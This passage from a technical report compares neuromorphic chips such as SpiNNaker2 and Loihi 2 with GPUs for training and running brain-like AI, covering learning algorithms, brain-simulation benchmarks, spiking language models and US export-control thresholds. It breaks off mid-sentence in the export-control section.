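In the example, all the synapses from one sender could share the same *p*. Neurons with adjustable thresholds need a separate trace for each synapse, and the program also has to store a running total of each weight's changes. Rostami and colleagues stored seven numbers for most synapses: the weight, the total of its changes, three numbers for the traces, and two for an optimiser that adjusts the size of each update.

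E-prop's memory saving was modest. An earlier overview of the chip, *SpiNNaker2* (2024), gives memory use on the one-second recordings as 682 KB for e-prop and 859 KB for BPTT. Rostami and colleagues also calculated that e-prop needs 360 neurons to match the accuracy of 256 neurons trained with BPTT. With 360 neurons, e-prop would use more memory than BPTT for any sequence shorter than about 600 steps.

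Even this comparison is probably biased towards e-prop, because the formula for BPTT includes e-prop's three trace numbers per synapse, which an ordinary BPTT program doesn't need. Without them, BPTT would take about 580 KB for the smaller network, less than e-prop. The case for e-prop depends on long sequences, and a brain-like AI that learns throughout its life would have a very long one.

The traces also take time to update. They fade at every step, so a simple program updates every synapse at every step, whether or not a spike has arrived. Korcsak-Gorzo and colleagues estimate that a typical neuron in the human cortex fires about three times a second. At that rate, the program updates each synapse about 3,000 times between two spikes if it uses the 0.1-millisecond steps common in brain simulations, or about 300 times if it uses 1-millisecond steps. Learning this way is therefore dense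 even when the network's activity is sparse. In Rostami and colleagues' program, calculating the gradients took about 70 per cent of the processor's time at each step.

Korcsak-Gorzo and colleagues removed most of this work by treating neurons and synapses differently. A cortical neuron has about 10,000 inputs and receives a spike roughly every 0.03 milliseconds, so the program updates the neuron at every step. It updates a synapse only when a spike arrives there. The program keeps a log of each neuron's recent learning signals and values of ψ, and uses it to calculate the synapse's new weight before that weight is needed. If the sending neuron did not spike during a training example, the program skips that example for the synapse. The network learned as well as with the simple method, and the program scaled to 2 million neurons. It runs on conventional computers, so event-driven learning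 does not in itself require a neuromorphic chip.

A GPU could also update every weight and trace at every step. Suppose a learner has 10 billion one-byte weights, each with a one-byte trace, and runs at 100 steps a second. Reading and rewriting all of them would move 4,000 GB a second, half of one B200's memory bandwidth. If the program instead read and rewrote seven 32-bit numbers per synapse, it would need seven B200s. Dense updates are wasteful, but their regularity suits a GPU, and a single learner of this size would still fit on one server.

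### E-prop on SpiNNaker2 and on a V100

Rostami and colleagues trained their speech network to recognise a few spoken commands. They used a prototype of SpiNNaker2 on a reprogrammable chip and divided the synapses among 12 cores. The cores had to exchange only spikes during a recording, and shared the output error at the end. The network was 91.12 per cent accurate, compared with an average of 91.2 per cent for the same method on an Nvidia V100, a data-centre GPU from 2017.

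Scholze and colleagues later moved the program to the finished chip and measured its power. They report that SpiNNaker2 needed 8 times less energy than the GPU, using a quantity they call effective energy:

effective energy = (share of the chip in use × idle power + additional power during training) × time

The last row of the table recalculates the energy with each chip's full idle power.

| | V100 | SpiNNaker2 |
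|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 100 | 1 |
| Training time | 1 hour 58 minutes | 500 hours |
| Share of the chip in use | 27% | 7.9% |
| Idle power | 44 W | 0.286 W |
| Additional power during training | 47.3 W | 0.0063 W |
| Effective energy | 419 kJ | 52 kJ |
| Energy with full idle power | 646 kJ | 525 kJ |

The eightfold advantage shrinks to a factor of 1.2. Idle power made up 98 per cent of SpiNNaker2's total, but Scholze and colleagues counted only a small share of it in the effective figure because the program used just 12 of the chip's 152 cores. This is reasonable if other programs keep the remaining cores busy, but in the experiment the whole chip drew power for 500 hours to train one network.

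They also expect that training could be much faster. A host computer fed the recordings to the chip, and they suggest storing the data in memory next to the chip instead and training several copies of the network in parallel. If 12 copies shared the work perfectly, training would take about 42 hours and 54 kJ, even counting full idle power, which is a twelfth of the energy the GPU used. But parallel copies need stored recordings, which a learner with a single live stream of experience doesn't have.

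For such a learner, the GPU must also use a batch size of one. Rostami and colleagues estimated that the V100 would then take 17 days, almost as long as SpiNNaker2. Idling alone would use about 65,000 kJ over that time, more than 120 times the energy SpiNNaker2 used. The GPU took 7 or 8 milliseconds for each step of a tiny network, so better software could certainly speed it up. But live speech arrives at the same rate on any chip, so idle power matters most, as it did with the gesture camera. A small GPU is a fairer comparison, and the Jetson in Scholze and colleagues' benchmark drew about 3 watts on small layers, ten times as much as SpiNNaker2.

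None of these figures includes the host computer. Over 500 hours, each watt the host draws adds 1,800 kJ, more than three times the energy the chip uses. SpiNNaker2's advantage in learning would therefore hold in a self-contained device such as a robot, but it could easily disappear if the chip needs a host PC.

### Backpropagation with spikes only

EventProp keeps the backward pass of BPTT but stores much less. Timo Wunderlich and Christian Pehle introduced it in *Event-Based Backpropagation can compute Exact Gradients for Spiking Neural Networks* (2020). The algorithm stores a neuron's state only when the neuron spikes, so memory grows with the number of spikes rather than the number of time steps. It then runs the network in reverse, sending error signals back along the paths the spikes took and updating each synapse's gradient only at the times when a spike crossed it. Unlike e-prop,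 EventProp computes the exact gradient. In a test with two neurons, its gradient matched a direct numerical check to within one part in ten million.

Béna, Wunderlich and colleagues (2024), in *Event-based backpropagation on the neuromorphic platform SpiNNaker2*, trained a network on the chip to tell which part of a yin-yang symbol a point lies in. The error signals travelled as extra data in the chip's packets, which would be difficult on many other neuromorphic chips. A training step took 61 milliseconds at 0.45 watts, using 27 millijoules. The same step on an RTX 4070 gaming GPU took 6.6 milliseconds at 13.5 watts, using 89 millijoules. SpiNNaker2 used 31 per cent of the GPU's energy but took nine times as long.

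The network had fewer than 1,000 weights, and 13.5 watts is a small fraction of what this GPU draws when busy. A larger batch would have used little more energy. Béna and colleagues also warn that other programs were running on the GPU's computer, and that the GPU figure would be higher if it included the rest of that machine. They call for a comparison with a small GPU under controlled conditions.

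EventProp still can't learn from an input until that input ends. Béna and colleagues propose processing the next input while the backward pass for the previous one is still running, which would cut the delay to about 30 milliseconds. That would be fast enough for many robots, as long as the events that matter fall within one short stretch of input.

### Learning from rewards on Loihi 2

In *All On-Board* (September 2026), Nesbit, Michel and colleagues ran an entire learning loop on Loihi 2, including a simulation of the task, which was to balance a pole on a moving cart. Arfa and colleagues used the same task on SpiNNaker2, but their networks had been trained off the chip. Loihi 2 used Q-learning, which keeps a table of how much future reward to expect from each action in each situation. The table covered 72 situations and two actions, so the network had 144 adjustable weights. After each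 action, the chip compared the expected reward with what happened and corrected the matching entry.

Nesbit and colleagues trained 1,000 learners on Loihi 2 and 1,000 on a laptop processor. At best, 36 per cent of the learners on Loihi 2 solved the task, compared with 62 per cent on the laptop. They attribute the gap mainly to Loihi 2's less precise arithmetic and simpler random numbers. Low precision is a general problem for on-chip learning because useful updates are often tiny. In the e-prop example, a learning rate of 0.001 instead of 0.1 would give a weight change of about 0.0001. An 8-bit weight that ranges from −1 to 1 can change only in steps of about 0.008, so most such updates would be rounded to zero unless the chip rounds some of them up at random.

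Loihi 2 took 58 microseconds per update and the laptop took 163. The claimed energy advantage of over 1,000 times counts only dynamic energy. With idle power included, Loihi 2 used 105 microjoules per action and the laptop used 7,024, which is 67 times as much. The laptop is also a weak baseline. Each update took more than 350,000 of its clock cycles, although the calculation should need only a few hundred operations, so most of that time was probably software overhead.

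Nesbit and colleagues give no matched comparison with a GPU. They explain that one would require a custom GPU program for both the task and the learning rule, and that such a small problem would be unlikely to use a GPU well anyway. As an illustration, they trained a learner on a V100S with standard software. It used about 1,000 times as much energy as Loihi 2 and took about ten times as long, but these differences reflect the software more than the GPU.

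Each update on Loihi 2 normally changes one weight in 144, whereas a simple e-prop program updates the traces of all its synapses at every step. We therefore can't tell from small learning systems whether Byrnes is right that a brain-like AI could leave most of its memory untouched at any moment. The answer depends on the learning rule, and nobody knows which rule a brain-like general AI would use.

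### Training on GPUs for neuromorphic chips

The best results on neuromorphic chips usually come from networks that were trained on GPUs. In *A Complete Pipeline for deploying SNNs with Synaptic Delays on Loihi 2*, Meszaros, Knight and colleagues (2025) trained spiking networks with EventProp on GPUs, reduced the weights to 8 bits, and loaded them onto Loihi 2 to recognise spoken digits, with almost no change in accuracy. When each device processed one recording at a time, Loihi 2 was up to 18 times faster than a Jetson Orin Nano and used about 250 times less energy.

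Some of the networks also had synaptic delays, so spikes took different times to arrive, as they do in the brain. Delays raised accuracy from 72 to 87 per cent in a network without recurrent connections. Loihi 2 has built-in support for delays, but a GPU program has to keep the delayed signals in memory, which limits the batch size. The table gives the energy per recording for the recurrent networks.

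| Recurrent network | Jetson, one recording | Jetson, most efficient batch | Loihi 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without delays | 85.0 mJ | 6.5 mJ (128 recordings) | 0.33 mJ |
| With delays | 93.3 mJ | 41.9 mJ (4 recordings) | 0.36 mJ |

In networks without delays, batching on the Jetson cuts Loihi 2's advantage to about 20 times. The Jetson also used 32-bit weights, and Meszaros and colleagues expect 8-bit weights to make it about four times more efficient on large batches, which would cut the advantage to about five times. Batching helps the Jetson much less when the network has delays, so this brain-like feature favours neuromorphic hardware. However, Loihi 2 supports delays of at most 62 steps, and networks without that limit were about 5 per cent more accurate.

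Researchers have practical reasons to train on GPUs. Rostami and colleagues trained their network ten times on the GPU but only once on the SpiNNaker2 prototype, because a single run took more than three weeks. Anyone developing a new algorithm has to try many versions, so such long runs are a serious drawback even if they save energy. GPUs also train spiking networks well with the right software. On GPUs, Meszaros and colleagues' EventProp program was up to ten times faster than another method for learning delays and used half the memory.

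For an AI that learns first and works afterwards, neuromorphic chips would therefore add to GPUs without replacing them, because the most demanding stage would still need GPUs. An AI that keeps learning while it works could also start from weights prepared on GPUs. Rostami and colleagues suggest training a speech network on a GPU and letting the device adapt it to a new word or speaker. *Rapid learning with phase-change memory-based in-memory computing through learning-to-learn* describes a more extreme version. A long preparation phase set the starting weights of a spiking network that generates robot motor commands, and a second network learned to produce good learning signals. Once the weights were on the neuromorphic hardware, a single e-prop update adapted the network to a new task.

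This approach works only for the kinds of learning the AI was prepared for. Rostami and colleagues point out that further training also makes a network forget what it learned before, and that their chip has no way to determine when learning is worth the energy. If a brain-like AI had to learn most of its abilities from its own experience, most of that learning would have to happen on the chip that ran it. No neuromorphic chip has yet learned more than a small task this way.

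### Mortal computation

All the training methods above assume that weights can move from one machine to another. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped popularize backpropagation, questioned this assumption in his 2022 paper *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*. A conventional computer keeps software separate from hardware, so a program survives when the machine breaks. Hinton called the alternative, in which what a machine has learned is lost when it breaks, mortal computation. An analogue device could store each weight as an electrical property, such as how easily a component conducts current, and multiply by letting current flow through it. This might use very little power, and manufacturers could tolerate large differences between devices. But each device would have to learn to use its own particular components, and its weights would be useless in any other.

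Backpropagation is poorly suited to such a device because it requires an accurate description of the calculation the network performed. Hinton's proposed replacement runs the network forwards twice, once on real data and once on false data. Each layer adjusts its weights to respond strongly to the real data and weakly to the false data, which doesn't require an exact description of the other layers. When the device fails, what it learned is lost unless another device has already been trained on examples of its outputs, which is much slower than copying weights.

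Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker2 are digital, so learning on them is not mortal, meaning that what a network learns can be copied to other hardware. Béna and colleagues put 22 identical copies of their network on one chip, gave each a different example, and combined what they learned. Nesbit and colleagues took the tables learned on Loihi 2 and tested them in ordinary software. Phase-change memory is an intermediate case. It is analogue, but engineers can load approximate weights from a conventional computer and then correct them on the device.

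Mortal computation would depend on special hardware more than any other version of brain-like AI, since nobody could move a trained system onto GPUs. Its learning rule, however, can run on conventional computers, where Hinton tested it in software. A developer with enough GPUs could run it on a larger scale and get a system that is easy to copy. The reason to build a system that can't be copied would be to save power and manufacturing cost.

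## The largest brain simulations and brain-inspired language models

Most of the networks in the tests so far were small enough to fit on one chip, so their spikes travelled only short distances. A brain-like general AI might need thousands of neuromorphic chips that exchange spikes at every step, and good results on one chip may not carry over to a system that large. The best evidence on larger systems comes from simulations of brain tissue, which researchers have run on many types of computer, and from language models that borrow features of the brain.

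### A square millimetre of cortex

The standard test is Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann's 2014 model of the tissue under one square millimetre of the cortex's surface. It has 77,169 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and about 300 million synapses. The neurons fire about three times a second on average, and each sends its spikes to about 3,900 others. The connections are random, so engineers can't keep most spikes local by placing connected neurons on the same core. One second of activity produces about 960 million synaptic events, which the computer must process in steps of 0.1 milliseconds. According to *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* (2021), larger brain networks are less densely connected and therefore easier to simulate relative to their size.

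*Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) collected the results up to 2023. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) added later ones, including its own. Several of the fastest systems use FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. In the table, a speed of 2 means the computer simulates two seconds of brain activity in one second.

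| Year | Hardware | Speed | Energy per synaptic event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 12 CPU servers | 0.41 | 9,940 nJ |
| 2018 | SpiNNaker | 0.05 | 4,400 nJ |
| 2018 | One V100 GPU | 0.54 | 470 nJ |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, 12 boards of 48 chips | 1.0 | 600 nJ |
| 2022 | Two CPU servers | 1.9 | 480 nJ |
| 2022 | IBM INC-3000, 345 FPGAs | 4.0 | 284 nJ |
| 2023 | One RTX 4090 gaming GPU | 3.7 | 74 nJ |
| 2023 | neuroAIx, 35 FPGAs | 20 | 48 nJ |
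| 2024 | One FPGA | 1.3 | 21 nJ |
| 2026 | Four Graphcore IPUs | 22.7 | 13 nJ |

The energy figures are only roughly comparable because some cover whole boards and others only the chips. Sources also disagree about the IBM machine. In *NeuroRing*, Al Hafiz and Podobas (2026) give figures of 783 nanojoules and 432 FPGAs for it. Their own system ran the model at 1.2 times real time on two FPGAs.

SpiNNaker was the first machine to run the model in real time, but a single GPU overtook it in 2021. The current leader is a third kind of chip, Graphcore's IPU, which was designed for ordinary machine learning and has no special circuits for spikes. Like a neuromorphic chip, it keeps memory beside its processors, with 624 kB of SRAM in each of its 1,472 cores. It was about six times as fast as the RTX 4090 and used less than a fifth of the energy, though the IPU's energy figure covers only the chips.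 This result supports placing memory beside processors, but it doesn't show that a fast simulation needs spiking hardware.

Speeding up a simulation by adding chips is hard. When Schöfmann and colleagues used eight IPUs instead of four, the speed fell from 22.7 to at most 15.6 times real time. Each core had less work, but communication between the chips took longer.

GPUs have a different limit, which is the time needed to start each program. Senk and colleagues explain that starting a GPU program takes at least 2.5 microseconds, and the simulator GeNN starts four in each step. Each step simulates 100 microseconds and the starts alone take at least 10, so GeNN cannot run faster than about ten times real time on any GPU.

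Schöfmann and colleagues list no published results for SpiNNaker2 or Loihi 2. Senk and colleagues expect SpiNNaker2 to be about ten times as energy-efficient as the first SpiNNaker. It would then use about 60 nanojoules per event, slightly less than the RTX 4090 but much more than the IPUs.

The table is somewhat unfair to neuromorphic designs, because the first SpiNNaker used a 130-nanometre manufacturing process and the RTX 4090 a 5-nanometre one. Senk and colleagues found that CPUs and GPUs sped up roughly with the square of the reduction in process size, and that SpiNNaker was far faster than this trend would predict. They think SpiNNaker-like or FPGA designs could plausibly reach 100 times real time on a newer process. So the design may well be better for this job, though developers have to choose among existing chips.

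The benchmark also leaves out learning, since its synapses never change. Senk and colleagues note that a program can regenerate the connections whenever it needs them instead of storing them, which saves a lot of memory. An AI that learns could not do this because its weights would depend on its experience.

### From a fly's brain to a human's

Real brains are less regular than the benchmark. Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, simulated the complete wiring of a fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. They merged synapses linking the same two neurons, leaving about 15 million connections, and fitted the network onto 12 Loihi 2 chips.

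Wang and colleagues first stimulated about 20 neurons that respond to sugar, and only about 0.3 per cent of the network's neurons were active. Loihi 2 simulated one second in 54 milliseconds, while Brian 2, a widely used simulator for conventional computers, took 4.4 seconds, or 82 times as long. When they made every neuron fire 40 times a second, Loihi 2 took 5.8 seconds and Brian 2 took 14. Loihi 2's advantage fell to 2.4 times, so it depends on sparse activity. They compared Loihi 2 with two general-purpose simulators but not with a program written for GPUs, although a GPU could easily hold a network of this size.

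Each chip in the fly simulation also held only about 1.25 million connections, around 1 per cent of Intel's stated maximum of 120 million. Some of the fly's neurons have more than 10,000 inputs, and the instructions for routing spikes reached their size limit while much of the memory was still free. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026), which simulated parts of a worm's nervous system, likewise suggests that storing and routing connections may limit such simulations more than the number of neurons does.

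The largest neuromorphic machines have much more capacity on paper. The table compares what they could hold with what conventional supercomputers have actually simulated.

| System | Hardware | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hala Point (capacity) | 1,152 Loihi 2 chips | 1.15 billion | 128 billion |
| Darwin Monkey (capacity) | 960 Darwin 3 chips | over 2 billion | over 100 billion |
| Dresden machine (capacity) | about 35,000 SpiNNaker2 chips | about 5 billion | depends on external memory |
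| K computer (simulated) | 82,944 nodes | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion |
| Fugaku (simulated, 2025) | 145,728 nodes | about 9 million, in detail | 26 billion |
| Digital Brain (simulated, 2024) | 14,012 GPUs | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion |
| LineShine (simulated, 2026) | 18,432 nodes | 86 billion | 100 trillion |

Intel gives Hala Point's maximum power as 2,600 watts, which is low for a machine with over a billion neurons. But Sandia National Laboratories' *1.15 billion artificial neurons arrive at Sandia* is mostly about future research on the machine, and the fly simulation, also from Sandia, needed only 12 chips. Zhejiang University, which built Darwin Monkey, announced in 2025 that the system had run a brain-inspired version of the language model DeepSeek and early simulations of several animal brains. These runs show that the system works, but not how it compares with GPUs.

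The Dresden figure in the table is the number of chips multiplied by 150,000 neurons per chip. The full-scale software is unfinished, and Scholze and colleagues acknowledge that the software for spiking networks can't yet use the chips' external memory. Until it can, each chip has to keep all its synapses in SRAM.

Conventional machines have simulated much larger networks, though often slowly. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) reports that the K computer in Japan took 2,482 seconds, or about 41 minutes, to simulate one second of activity. The 2025 simulation of a mouse's cortex on Fugaku, K's successor, was smaller but much more detailed. It covered 86 brain regions and, according to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025), modelled the branches of individual neurons. It took about 32 seconds per simulated second, according to a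 blog post, *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025). This level of detail is useful for studying disease, but a developer of brain-like AI would have little reason to include it.

The largest of these simulations has as many neurons as a human brain, and its synapse count matches the lower estimates for one. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (*CerebroSim*, 2026) ran it on LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer built from general-purpose processors. They report 24.4 quadrillion operations a second, only about 1 per cent of the peak speed of the nodes they used, so brain simulation is a poor fit for this hardware. The average message between processors was only 357 bytes, too short to use the network links efficiently, so the team combined small messages. This and related changes made the program 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast.

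Feng and colleagues give no speed relative to real time, and their synapses are static. They saved memory by regenerating synapses from a random seed, which would not work in a network that learns. LineShine would still have enough memory for such a network, though learning at this scale could be extremely slow. If each synapse needed seven 32-bit numbers, as in the e-prop program on SpiNNaker2, 100 trillion synapses would take up 2.8 million GB, and the nodes had about 10.6 million GB.

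### How many chips a brain-sized network would need

Byrnes and Cannell disagree about how much the brain stores, so the table uses both 100 TB, for 100 trillion synapses at one byte each, and 100 GB, for a compressed store. One byte is a natural choice because Loihi 2 uses 8-bit weights (*Event-driven Robust Fitting on Neuromorphic Hardware*, 2025). The GPU in the table has 141 GB of memory, like Nvidia's H200.

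| Hardware and assumption | 100 trillion synapses | 100 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2, using all 31 MB for weights | 3.2 million chips | 3,200 chips |
| Loihi 2, packed as loosely as the fly brain | 80 million chips | 80,000 chips |
| SpiNNaker2, SRAM only | 5 million chips | 5,000 chips |
| SpiNNaker2, with 8 GB of external memory | 12,500 chips | 13 chips |
| GPU with 141 GB | 710 GPUs | 1 GPU |

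The earlier estimate of 800,000 Loihi 2 chips used Intel's maximum of 120 million synapses per chip. That maximum allows only about two bits per synapse, so it probably relies on very small or shared weights. At one byte per synapse, the whole Hala Point system, with about 36 GB of memory, would hold about a quarter as many synapses as one H200.

These sums count only weights, but a program also has to record where each connection leads. Schöfmann and colleagues used seven bytes per synapse: four for the weight, one for the delay and two for the target neuron. Seven bytes per synapse would raise the GPU count for the larger network from 710 to about 5,000, and the neuromorphic counts by the same factor. Far fewer GPUs than neuromorphic chips would still be needed, unless the neuromorphic chips have external memory.

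Neuromorphic chips do better if the limit is the rate of synaptic events. At SpiNNaker2's 1.8 billion events a second per chip, the brain's estimated 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ events a second would need:

10¹³ ÷ (1.8 × 10⁹) ≈ 5,600 chips

10¹⁴ ÷ (1.8 × 10⁹) ≈ 56,000 chips

The Dresden machine, with its 35,000 chips, falls within this range. It could also store 100 trillion one-byte weights if each chip had about 3 GB of external memory. By this calculation, a neuromorphic computer of roughly the right size for a brain already exists. The calculation assumes that steps last 1 millisecond, that every core is fully used but none is overloaded, and that links between chips never delay spikes. It also assumes that the chips can fetch weights from external memory as fast as they use them. The IPU and fly-brain results give reasons to doubt most of these assumptions.

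The equivalent figure for GPUs is very uncertain. In the benchmark, the RTX 4090 ran at 3.7 times real time and processed about 3.5 billion events a second, twice as many as a SpiNNaker2 chip. At that rate, 10¹⁴ events a second would take about 28,000 cards, whereas Cannell's method, which considers only memory bandwidth, gives 100. The benchmark understates the card's speed because each step contains only about 96,000 events. The GPU takes 27 microseconds per step, but at full memory bandwidth it could read that many one-byte weights in about 0.1 microseconds. A much larger network with longer steps would give the GPU far more events to process in each step, so the real number of cards is probably well below 28,000.

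Energy is the best remaining argument for neuromorphic chips at this scale. A SpiNNaker2 chip draws 1.25 watts on a standard test program. If it drew the same power at its maximum event rate, it would use about 0.7 nanojoules per event, and 56,000 chips would draw 70 kilowatts. At the RTX 4090's 74 nanojoules per event, processing events at the same total rate would take 7.4 megawatts.

But energy figures for single chips tend to be too low. *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019) mentions earlier results of 20 and 110 nanojoules per event for the first SpiNNaker. On the cortical benchmark, it used 600 nanojoules per event, even after its programmers had improved the software. If SpiNNaker2 needed the 60 nanojoules per event that Senk and colleagues' estimate implies, it would draw 6 megawatts, almost as much as the GPUs.

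### Brain-inspired language models

Language models test scale differently because they do useful work and have strong competitors on GPUs. The largest brain-inspired ones come from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. *SpikingBrain* (2025) presents two models, one with 7 billion weights and one with 76 billion that uses about 12 billion of them for each word. Its developers trained them on hundreds of GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX. They report that the models match many open-source transformers with less than 2 per cent of the usual training data. That figure makes the training look more efficient than it was, because it leaves out the data used to train the existing model they started from.

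In *SpikingBrain2.0*, Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) describe converting Qwen3-4B, an ordinary transformer, into the successor, a model with 5 billion weights. The conversion took 4,656 hours of A100 time, or about a week on 32 GPUs. The new model kept over 95 per cent of the original's performance on general tests. With an input of 4 million tokens, it produced its first token in a tenth of the time.

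This increase in speed comes mostly from making fewer comparisons between tokens, not from spikes. An ordinary transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so long inputs require a great deal of computation. SpikingBrain2.0 replaces most of these comparisons with a compact memory that it updates as it reads, and most of its other layers compare each token with only some of the earlier ones. These changes save time on an ordinary GPU.

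At a later stage, the model can convert the numbers that pass between its layers into spikes. Each number becomes an 8-bit integer, which is then spread over seven time steps, one for each binary digit after the sign. The number 5, for example, is 0000101 in binary, so it becomes two spikes and five silent steps. A chip could then replace each multiplication with a few additions. On average, 64 per cent of the steps were silent, which leaves about 2.5 spikes per number. Performance fell by only 0.69 per cent.

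Pan and colleagues designed a circuit for the spiking version but did not run it on a neuromorphic chip. In simulation, they found that the circuit would use 46.5 per cent less power and 70.6 per cent less area than one for ordinary 8-bit multiplication. That gain is useful but much smaller than the 40-fold energy saving they cite for the first SpikingBrain, which was a theoretical comparison with 16-bit arithmetic. For GPUs they made a separate version without spikes, which uses 8-bit floating-point numbers. With an input of 250,000 tokens, it produced its first token 2.5 times sooner.

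A smaller model, with 370 million weights, has run on Loihi 2 itself. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* starts from a language model whose weight matrices contain only −1, 0 and 1, so the chip can subtract, skip or add each input instead of multiplying. The model also carries a state from one token to the next, as Loihi 2's neurons do from step to step. In preliminary results, Loihi 2 processed up to three times as many tokens per second as a small Nvidia GPU running transformers of similar size, and used half the energy.

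A threefold gain is much less than the 42-fold gain Loihi 2 achieved on speech, and the baseline was again a small GPU. Larger models would also need many more chips. At one byte per weight, the 76-billion-weight SpikingBrain would take about 2,450 Loihi 2 chips, twice as many as Hala Point has, but would fit on one H200.

These models provide little evidence about brain-like learning, because their developers trained them on stored text with backpropagation and their weights stay fixed in use. They do show that a large network can have some of the brain's features, such as sparse activity and recurrent memory, and still be competitive on GPUs.

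### The hardware lottery

In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher then at Google, says an idea wins the "hardware lottery" if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is deep learning. Researchers had developed backpropagation and convolutional networks by the end of the 1980s, but these only became dominant after 2012, when people began training them on GPUs designed for video games. Promising ideas can also lose, and Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, an alternative way to recognise images, whose operations ran slowly on chips designed for large matrix multiplications.

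If her argument is right, the first brain-like AI will have a form that suits GPUs. Researchers can test an idea that runs well on a GPU many times a week, but they may test a less suitable one only once. Over the years, the ideas that suit GPUs will improve faster, even if both kinds started out equally good.

Spiking language models are already being simplified so that they can be trained on GPUs. Pan and colleagues explain that realistic spiking neurons are poorly suited to large-scale GPU training. Recent designs leave out the non-linear reset and other complicated behaviour, and keep only a spike-like code that a neuromorphic chip could use later. The parallel training methods for recurrent networks make a similar compromise when they stop units in the same layer from influencing one another.

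The prediction could still fail if brain-like learning depends on the features that researchers remove. They would then have to run an algorithm that suits GPUs poorly or wait for better chips. The cortical benchmark suggests they would not have to wait. Its designers did not adapt it to suit GPUs, yet a gaming card ran it at almost four times real time. The fastest machine was only about six times as fast as the card, a difference that would inconvenience a research project but rarely stop it.

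Hooker's argument also weakens some of the evidence in favour of GPUs. If researchers mostly develop algorithms that suit GPUs, we should expect the successful ones to run well there. An algorithm with scattered activity and constant learning might be better, but few people would have tried it at scale. This bias makes it harder to tell what the best possible hardware would be. It does help predict which hardware the first brain-like AI will use, since the same researchers are likely to build it.

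Software also affects which algorithms win the hardware lottery, though AI may be reducing its influence. SpiNNaker went from a twentieth of real-time speed to real time within about a year, on the same type of chip, because programmers found a better way to divide up the work. AI agents can now do much of this programming, including writing GPU kernels and moving programs to unfamiliar hardware, so trying an unusual algorithm takes less work than it did when Hooker wrote. Neuromorphic chips could gain the most because their software is the least developed. Wang and colleagues, for example, had to design their own method for dividing the fly's brain among Loihi 2's cores.

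But easier programming helps GPUs as well. An AI agent that can write a good program for Loihi 2 can also write a GPU kernel that skips silent units or keeps a small recurrent network in SRAM, which removes some of the reasons for leaving GPUs. Better software also can't increase Loihi 2's 31 MB of memory per chip, and Intel still makes it only as a research chip. AI-written software could make a later move to neuromorphic hardware much quicker, but only if someone manufactures suitable chips in large numbers.

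## Whether export-control definitions cover neuromorphic chips

A company that manufactured neuromorphic chips in large numbers could export today's designs without the kind of licence the United States requires for advanced AI chips, because the main US limits are based on how much dense arithmetic a chip can do, and neuromorphic chips do little of it. But the same regulations contain an older entry for "neural computers" that applies at any speed and may well cover Loihi 2, and British rules are even broader.

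The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, writes and applies the American rules. Its *Commerce Control List* gives each kind of controlled product an export control classification number (ECCN) and states which destinations require a licence. The entry for advanced AI chips is ECCN 3A090, which BIS created in October 2022 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replaced the entry's original tests with simpler ones, aiming to keep China from using such chips to modernise its military.

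### How the US rule measures a chip

As of August 2026, 3A090 applies to integrated circuits with at least one digital processing unit, if their performance reaches certain limits. Its examples include GPUs, neural processors, in-memory processors and custom chips, so a neuromorphic design is not exempt in itself. The main measure is total processing performance:

total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

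MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions of MACs per second. The formula doubles it because chip makers count a MAC as two operations. TPP is therefore the speed on the data sheet, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length.

The bit length is the length of the longer of the two numbers the chip multiplies. An 8-bit weight times a 4-bit input counts as 8 bits, and the length of the running total does not matter. A chip performing 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one performing 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest TPP counts. If it has several processing units, the exporter adds up their TPPs. The exporter must also use the highest speed the maker claims in a manual or brochure, even if no real program reaches it.

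Nvidia's GPUs have one peak speed for dense matrices and another, twice as high, for matrices with the 2:4 pattern of zeros. Only the dense speed counts toward TPP. This rule matters more for neuromorphic chips, because their main advantage is skipping work. If a chip reaches the same result as a GPU with a hundredth of the multiplications, its TPP still reflects only the multiplications it can perform, not the ones it avoids.

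The other measure is performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The applicable area includes only logic chips with non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon. Manufacturers have used these transistors since roughly the 16-nanometre generation. Memory beside the processor does not count. BIS introduced the density test in 2023 because buyers could otherwise have matched a restricted chip by combining several smaller ones.

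| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Only the limit of 4,800 applies to a chip that is not designed or marketed for data centres. This exemption would help most neuromorphic chips, which are usually meant for sensors, robots and other small devices.

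The text requires a licence to export chips under 3A090.a to any destination. That requirement comes from the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), but BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. For chips under 3A090.b, the requirement covers the United Arab Emirates, China and many other countries. In 2023 BIS adopted a presumption that it would refuse licences for China, but since January 2026 it has considered some chips with low enough performance and DRAM bandwidth case by case. Paragraph 3A090.c covers HBM.

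### SpiNNaker2 and Loihi 2

SpiNNaker2's matrix units can perform 5.84 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

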